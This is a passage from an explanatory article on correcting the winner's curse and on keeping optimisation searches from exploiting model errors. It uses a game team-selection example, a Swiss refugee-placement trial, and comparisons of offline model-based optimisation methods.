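A Swiss trial applies an equivalent test to GeoMatch, a refugee placement tool from the research group behind the 2018 proposal. According to Stanford University, about half of the asylum seekers in the trial receive a GeoMatch recommendation for one of the country's 26 cantons, and the authorities place the rest in the traditional way. Because the trial assigns people at random, it needs neither a model of employment nor a long record of chance matches. If the true gain were 13.2 percentage points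 from a base of 33.7%, about 170 people in each group would be enough to detect it at the same error rates, assuming independent outcomes.

The Swiss recommendations are slow to check because they aim to improve employment after three years. The Global Compact on Refugees' undated page *GeoMatch* reports that the tool had helped to place over 1,000 families since 2020, but that outcomes were not yet ready to analyse. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), updated in March 2024, quotes the responsible Swiss minister, Beat Jans, who still described the increase in employment as a prediction.

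### When the employers test several teams

Suppose the employers try 20 teams for 75 games each and pick the one that wins most. If every team truly wins 75% of its games, each recorded win rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the 20 will average about 84%. This is the optimiser's curse again, but without a model. An ordinary 95% interval around the winner's record would contain its true win rate only about 60% of the time, because it misses if any of the 20 teams has a lucky enough run, and each has about a 2.5% chance of one (0.975<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.60).

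The easiest solution is to have the winner play another 75 games and count only those. This adds 5% to the number of games and makes the ordinary interval valid again. If the winner can't play more games, the analyst can correct the interval instead.

One correction widens the interval to cover all 20 teams at once, so it covers the winner whichever team that is. The interval then extends about 15 points either side instead of 10, even if the winner is so far ahead that luck is very unlikely to have put it first.

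Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed a more adaptive approach in *Inference on Winners* (2024). Their conditional interval takes into account that the winner's score must have been higher than the runner-up's, since otherwise nobody would be computing an interval for it. Here is what that implies for a winner with a recorded win rate of 80% and a standard error of 5 points, if the scores are independent and roughly normal:

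| Lead over the runner-up | Ordinary interval | Conditional interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 70% to 90% | 70% to 90% |
| 5 points | 70% to 90% | 60% to 90% |
| 1 point | 70% to 90% | 0% to 87% |

A clear winner needs almost no correction. With a near-tie, the conditional interval includes nearly every possible win rate and is useless.

The same researchers therefore proposed a hybrid interval, and *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a derivation. The analyst first computes a lower limit for every team, set so that all the limits hold at once with, say, 99.5% probability. The conditional calculation then assumes they do, and uses a level of 0.95 ÷ 0.995 so that the overall coverage is still at least 95%. With 20 teams, the winner's lower limit is never more than 17.4 points below its score, so in the near-tie the interval would start no lower than 62.6%.

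The tradeoff, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains, is that the hybrid is right 95% of the time over all possible contests, but not necessarily over those that a particular team wins. Its intervals could be right 99% of the time when a strong team wins and only 70% of the time when a weak one does, and still average 95%. An analyst who wants a guarantee about the team that actually won needs conditional coverage. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) offers a method that provides this for each of several winners, which would suit employers who want to keep a shortlist.

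Zrnic and Fithian describe another method, the "zoom correction", in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024). It considers every combination of the candidates' true values, discards those that a statistical test rejects, and reports the range that remains for the winner. That range is also a valid interval for the true value of the best candidate, even if that candidate did not win.

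Berman and colleagues found that the best way to get a single corrected estimate depends on how close the candidates are. When they are nearly equal, cross-fitting is best at removing bias, and a bootstrap correction has the smallest mean squared error. Cross-fitting picks a winner with one part of the data and scores it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results.

These corrections suit recorded win rates because each team's rate is unbiased before anyone picks the best team, whereas model forecasts are often biased from the start. If Peterson had put a corrected interval around his 75.5%, it could have allowed for the luck of being first among 11,628 teams. But if the model systematically overrated Nullifying Nightmare against this opponent, the whole interval would still have been too high.

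## How can the search be kept from exploiting the model's errors?

The checks described so far start once a search has picked a team. An analyst can also change the search, or the predictor behind it, so that a badly overrated team is less likely to come first. A small invented example shows how each method alters the pick. Five teams could face the same opponent, and several models have rated each one:

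| Team | Average prediction | Uncertainty | Similar past games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 12 points | 4 |
| B | 75% | 4 points | 45 |
| C | 72% | 2 points | 9 |
| D | 70% | 3 points | 300 |
| E | 67% | 1 point | 800 |

An ordinary search picks A.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

To estimate uncertainty, the analyst can fit several models to the same records, each with different random numbers or a different resample of the games. A team's prediction V is the average of the models' predictions, and its uncertainty s is their standard deviation. If five models give team B 69%, 73%, 75%, 77% and 81%, V is 75% and s is √((36 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 36) ÷ 5) = 4 percentage points.

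The search ranks the teams by V − ks, where k sets the strength of the caution:

| Team | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **78** | 66 | 54 | 6 |
| B | 75 | **71** | 67 | 51 |
| C | 72 | 70 | **68** | 60 |
| D | 70 | 67 | 64 | 52 |
| E | 67 | 66 | 65 | **61** |

Shrinkage would also pick B if true win rates averaged 45% with a standard deviation of 12 points.

A short argument shows what the penalty achieves. Suppose no team's prediction is wrong by more than ks, using that team's own s. If c is the chosen team, b is the truly best one and μ is a true value, then

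μ<sub>c</sub> ≥ V<sub>c</sub> − ks<sub>c</sub> ≥ V<sub>b</sub> − ks<sub>b</sub> ≥ μ<sub>b</sub> − 2ks<sub>b</sub>.

The regret therefore cannot exceed 2ks<sub>b</sub>. With the penalty, this limit depends only on the uncertainty about the best team, whereas the limit for an ordinary search depends on the largest error among all the teams. If k = 1, the regret is at most 8 points when B is truly the best team, but could be as much as 24 when A is. The penalty therefore works well when the best team is familiar, but the search can miss that team when it is unusual.

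The argument holds only if s reflects the real error. Team C has only nine similar past games, yet the models' predictions for it differ very little, perhaps only because the models share an error. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for choosing a design from a fixed set of past results and concludes that groups of models and similar techniques still don't provide a robust measure of uncertainty.

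Another approach is to train a single model that is less fragile. In *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) shift a model's internal parameters by small random amounts and penalise the model if its average prediction often moves by more than a set threshold. They report consistent improvements from adding this penalty to existing methods. But they average over the recorded designs, so a model could pass the test even if its prediction for a rare design is fragile.

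### Staying where there are records

A coverage limit is based on the number of similar past games, regardless of how closely the models agree. If the analyst requires at least 30 similar games, the search picks B, and if the analyst requires at least 100, it picks D. Both limits exclude C, which the uncertainty penalty favoured at k = 2.

Counting similar games is difficult when candidates have many features. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, train a second network, called a critic, to give higher scores to recorded designs than to the search's proposals. The search then maximises

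prediction − λ × (average critic score of the records − critic score of the proposal),

so it loses value by proposing designs that look unlike the records. The method adjusts λ, the strength of the penalty, as the search proceeds.

One of their tasks was to find molecules that score highly on a measure of how strongly they repel water. Only 2.7% of the recorded molecules had two or more rings of carbon atoms. The predictor's typical error was 25.5 for those molecules, compared with 4.6 for all of them. In the example the researchers show, the unrestricted search proposed a molecule with two rings, and the restricted search proposed one with none. The results depended on how many proposals they could test:

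| Average true score over ten runs | Unrestricted search | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Top proposal only | −52.5 | 21.3 |
| Best of 128 proposals | 135.3 | 122.1 |

The best recorded molecule scored 11.3. The scores varied a lot between runs, especially for single proposals, but the pattern makes sense. Unfamiliar molecules included some very bad and some very good ones, and the critic steered the search away from both. When only one molecule can be tested, avoiding the bad ones matters more.

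The evidence from *Heroes of the Storm* is less favourable to coverage limits. Requiring every set of three teammates to have appeared together at least 25 times would exclude most of the search's teams, although the predictor was no less reliable for rare human teams. The rule might therefore remove many good teams for little benefit. In the puzzle, a coverage limit on teams would not have helped much, because it was the opponent that was rare. A minimum of three past games against that opponent would have excluded every team.

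An analyst can also limit the search to teams similar to one that is already well tested. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for several kinds of problem that a search can find a good option if the model is accurate about the options the search visits, even if it is wrong elsewhere. An exhaustive search visits all 11,628 teams, but a search that starts from a well-tested team and changes one character has only 5 × 14 = 70 alternatives to rate. If all the teams are equally good and their ratings have independent errors of 5 points, the highest-rated of the 70 looks about 12 points too good, compared with 19 for the exhaustive search. However, the limited search can't find a much better team that is several changes away.

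### Picking at random near the top

The analyst can also pick at random from, say, the top 1% of predictions instead of always taking the highest. In the table, a random pick from the top three gives A, B and C a one-in-three chance each. This method doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty or coverage.

The method limits the harm from rare, large errors. If a share f of all candidates is badly overrated and the analyst picks evenly from the top share q, the chance of picking an overrated one is at most f ÷ q, because even if they all reach the top group they make up only that share of it. In the earlier example of a predictor that overrated 12 teams by 30 points, the search picked one of them about 89% of the time. The top 1% contains 116 teams, so a random pick from it would be one of the 12 at most 10% of the time, and in that example about 8%. The average true win rates would be:

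| | Highest prediction | Random pick from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 overrated teams | 65% | 70% |
| No overrated teams | 84% | 72% |

Choosing at random therefore gains 5 points if the faults exist and loses 12 if they don't. It also doesn't help with an error that affects most of the top group, such as consistently overrating one character.

Kim and colleagues describe a softer version that uses generative flow networks, which learn to propose candidates with probability proportional to R<sup>β</sup>, where R is the predicted value and β sets how strongly the sampling favors high predictions. For the five teams, β = 1 gives A a 22% chance and E a 19% chance, while β = 10 gives them 37% and 8%. With thousands of teams, a low β would mostly produce ordinary ones because most teams are ordinary. Kim and colleagues consider this sampling attractive when the predictor is imperfect because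 it yields a varied set of good candidates instead of one extreme.

### Training the model to be cautious

All the methods above except Dao and colleagues' leave the predictor alone. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, instead train the predictor itself to give low ratings to the designs that a search would exploit:

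1. Start from a recorded design and change it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. After 50 steps, the design may have a high prediction that it does not deserve.
2. Adjust the model so that it fits the recorded results but also gives lower predictions to the designs from step 1, relative to the recorded designs.
3. Repeat both steps throughout training, because each adjustment can create new overrated designs.
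4. Start from the best recorded design and take 50 steps again, this time using the finished model. Keeping the same number of steps should keep this search in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

For a team, which has no small steps, the analyst could swap one character at a time. The training minimises

½ E<sub>D</sub>[(f(x) − y)²] + α(E<sub>μ</sub>[f(x)] − E<sub>D</sub>[f(x)]).

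Here f(x) is the prediction for design x and y is its recorded result. E<sub>D</sub> is the average over the records, and E<sub>μ</sub> is the average over the designs that step 1 finds. The first term is the usual squared error, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty is a difference between two averages, the model cannot reduce it by lowering every prediction by the same amount.

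A simplified case shows what the penalty does. Suppose the model could set each design's prediction separately. Let V be the prediction without the penalty, d the design's share of the records and m the share of searches that end at it. The part of the loss that depends on this design is ½d(f − V)² + α(m − d)f, which is smallest when

f = V + α(1 − m ÷ d).

The penalty therefore lowers the predictions for teams that make up a larger share of search results than of the records, and slightly raises the others. In this example, the records are the similar past games in the table, and α is 1 point. If 5% of searches end at A, 10% at B, 5% at C, 30% at D and 50% at E, the new predictions are 64.5%, 73.4%, 66.6%, 69.8% and 67.3%, and the pick changes from A to B. A real network can't set each team's prediction separately, so lowering A's would also lower those of similar teams.

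Trabucco and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the average prediction for the designs that searches find is no higher than their average true value. This bound applies to the average, so an individual pick can still be overrated.

They tested the conservative model on seven tasks, letting each method propose 128 designs and counting only the best. The conservative model was the best or within one standard deviation of the best on four tasks. Its average score was 0.985, against 0.852 for the runner-up, an ordinary search on the average of several models. Most of that lead came from one task, setting the 5,126 weights of a controller for a hopping robot. Without that task, the conservative model's average is 0.807 and the best rival's is 0.799. In a search for superconducting materials, the conservative model did worse than an ordinary search on a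 single model, scoring 0.439 against 0.518.

### What later comparisons found

In 2026 Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five tasks, again counting the best of 128 proposals. These are the scores for the simpler methods:

| Task | Best recorded design | Ordinary search | Search on the lowest of several predictions | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot body (Ant) | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.282 | 0.916 |
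| Robot body (D'Kitty) | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.884 | 0.949 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.460 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.953 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.644 |

The conservative model helped a lot on one task and somewhat on another, but did the same or worse on the rest. Its average rank was 10.3 out of 25, compared with 12.0 for an ordinary search. Taking the lowest of several models' predictions, a simple form of the uncertainty penalty, ranked 11.6, while taking their average ranked 11.8, so caution based on disagreement between models added almost nothing here.

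Qian and colleagues' own method came first, with an average rank of 3.1. It arranges recorded designs into sequences that lead towards better results, trains a model to continue such sequences, and picks a varied set from the most promising proposals. Qian and colleagues say their proofs motivated this method but do not formally apply to it.

New methods often do better in the papers that introduce them than in later comparisons. *RoMA*, which smooths a network's predictions around the designs being considered, reported beating every rival on four of six tasks, but its average rank was 20.1 among the 25 methods in the 2026 comparison. Yao and colleagues' method had the best average rank among 16 methods in their own tests, but its average rank was 21.1 in the 2026 comparison. The comparisons used different sets of tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

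The benchmarks have problems too. According to Kim and colleagues, the two DNA tasks allow so few designs that even a simple search gets impressive results. Another fitted model scores the superconductors, so a method can do well by exploiting that model's errors. Kim and colleagues add that it is often unclear whether a published gain came from a better predictor, a better search or luck.

Tests of a single pick matter most to employers who will field one team. Yao and colleagues compared 16 methods, and the conservative model had the second-best average rank when they counted only each method's top proposal, but the tenth-best when they counted the best of 128. This is reasonable evidence that caution helps more when there is only one attempt. Even then, a model can be too cautious. On the 8-letter DNA task, the conservative model's single pick scored 0.439 on average, the same as the best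 sequence already in the records.

### Building in what is known about the game

Caution makes the analyst avoid regions where the model may be wrong. Known structure can make the model right there. In the puzzle, for example, the two sides follow the same rules. Let h(a, b) be any score that a model gives to line-up a against line-up b. If the predicted chance for a is

p(a, b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(h(a, b) − h(b, a))</sup>),

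then swapping the sides reverses the sign of the exponent, so p(b, a) is always 1 − p(a, b). Training on side-swapped records, as simon did, only encourages a model to learn this. The formula guarantees it. The model also no longer has to learn about each character separately on Green and Blue, so an average pair of opposing characters has about 9,000 games to learn from instead of 4,500. But symmetry cannot correct an error that is the same on both sides.

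The rules themselves give much more help once the analyst has guessed them. Suppose the analyst suspects that a match is a series of duels in which the winner stays on. Let w<sub>ij</sub> be the chance that character i beats character j. While i and j are fighting, with sets S and T of teammates still waiting, i's side has a chance of winning the match equal to

P(i, S; j, T) = w<sub>ij</sub> × [average of P(i, S; k, T without k) over each k in T] + (1 − w<sub>ij</sub>) × [average of P(l, S without l; j, T) over each l in S].

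If T is empty, the first bracket is 1, and if S is empty, the second is 0. A computer can work backwards from the last duel to the start of the match. With 19 characters, the model has only 19 × 18 ÷ 2 = 171 unknown chances to estimate, and all 65,535 games help estimate them. The model would also correctly give five Fire characters no chance against four Earth characters and a Water one, even if the records included no such game.

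A wrong guess about the rules creates a new error that the search can exploit. An analyst who worked out the elements and levels but missed that level 1 beats level 6 would expect Arch-Alligator to lose to Tidehollow Tyrant. The model would then predict that Arch-Alligator beats one of the five known opponents instead of two, and the search might leave it out of the recommended team, although the best team includes it. This mistake is easy to catch because each such pair met in thousands of games. An exception that affects only a rare combination would be much harder to notice.

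Some methods infer the structure from data, for example by finding which inputs affect the result jointly and which separately. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) reports that building such structure into a model designed for quantum computers led to better designs, both with and without a conservative penalty. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, however, a method of this kind ranked 14.2, below an ordinary search. Structure that an analyst knows to be true is safer than structure inferred from the same limited records.

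### Playing the top candidates and refitting

New matches add data on the teams the search picks. The analyst runs the search, has the employers play the top few teams, adds the results to the records, refits the model and searches again. Suppose team A wins 24 of 40 games against the opponent's line-up, or 60%, with a standard error of 7.7 points. Averaging this result with the model's 78%, each weighted by its precision, gives about 65%, so B now leads.

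When choosing which teams to test, the analyst can rank them by V + ks, because testing a team with a high but uncertain prediction is the most informative. The analyst should choose the final team by V − ks, which penalizes uncertainty. With k = 1, the employers would test A first but field B if no more games were possible.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, measured the benefit of such testing on a problem with a known answer, choosing the settings of a boosted-tree model from 1,152 combinations. They reached a target quality after 94 tests when they used a predictor to choose what to test, compared with 204 when they chose settings at random. They also fitted a predictor only to the worse half of the settings. When they accepted its top pick without a test, the predicted score was 0.43 and the actual score was 0.34. When they used this predictor only to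 propose tests, many of the tests were wasted, but the final choice was still based on real results.

Two more of Ma and Zhao's experiments show a weakness in testing only the top predictions. In one, they took perfect predictions and raised some of them. Correcting the highest predictions first made the model's picks reliable again after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting predictions at random failed in every case they tried, even after 6,400 corrections. All the errors were overestimates, so they were concentrated among the highest predictions.

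Fitted models also underrate some candidates. In the other experiment, Ma and Zhao counted how many training results a model needed before tests could guarantee that its picks from 100 candidates would rarely fall well short of the best. On the harder problem, for which they report the figures, a model trained on its own predicted winners needed 1,800 results, compared with 600 for one trained on randomly chosen candidates. The reason is that testing only predicted winners misses good candidates that the model underrates. In Peterson's model, for example, the best team was not among the top ten, so playing only those ten would never have tested it. The employers should therefore use some of their games to test teams outside the top group. It also helps to vary the choices, for example by playing the best-rated team from each of several groups of similar line-ups.

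The main drawback is time, since even the rough test of one team described earlier takes about 75 games. The analyst should also refit the model only on games that people played. If the model's own predictions are recorded as results, the records can appear to confirm its errors.

### Deciding how much caution to use

Every method here except built-in structure has a setting that can change the pick. In the five-team example, k = 1 gives B and k = 2 gives C. An ordinary held-out score is no help in choosing k, because k doesn't affect how well the models predict ordinary games. For a conservative model the score can be misleading, because the penalty is meant to make the predictions fit the records less closely.

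Yao and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalty strengths and found none best on all eight of their tasks. Trabucco and colleagues replaced α with a limit on how far the average prediction for searched designs may exceed that for recorded ones. They used one limit for all tasks with continuous designs and another for all those with discrete designs. To examine the choice, they compared limits by the true scores of the resulting designs, which an analyst with only past records does not have. Dao and colleagues also used true scores to look for good settings, but a procedure that used only the records gave the same values.

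One possible substitute is to hide the best recorded results, run the whole method on the rest, and see which setting leads to designs like the hidden ones. Kim and colleagues point out that this deprives the model of some of its most useful records. The test also covers only good designs that somebody has already tried.

Settings that produce a reliable model once may not do so again. Ma and Zhao fitted a cautious model twice with the same recipe, training it to predict a value that the true result should exceed 80% of the time. When the models picked from groups of 100 candidates, one model's predictions were reliable for its picks, but the other's picks fell below the predicted value by more than the allowed margin 30% of the time. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend testing each fitted model by having it pick from many random groups of candidates, measuring only its picks, and repeating the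 test after every refit.
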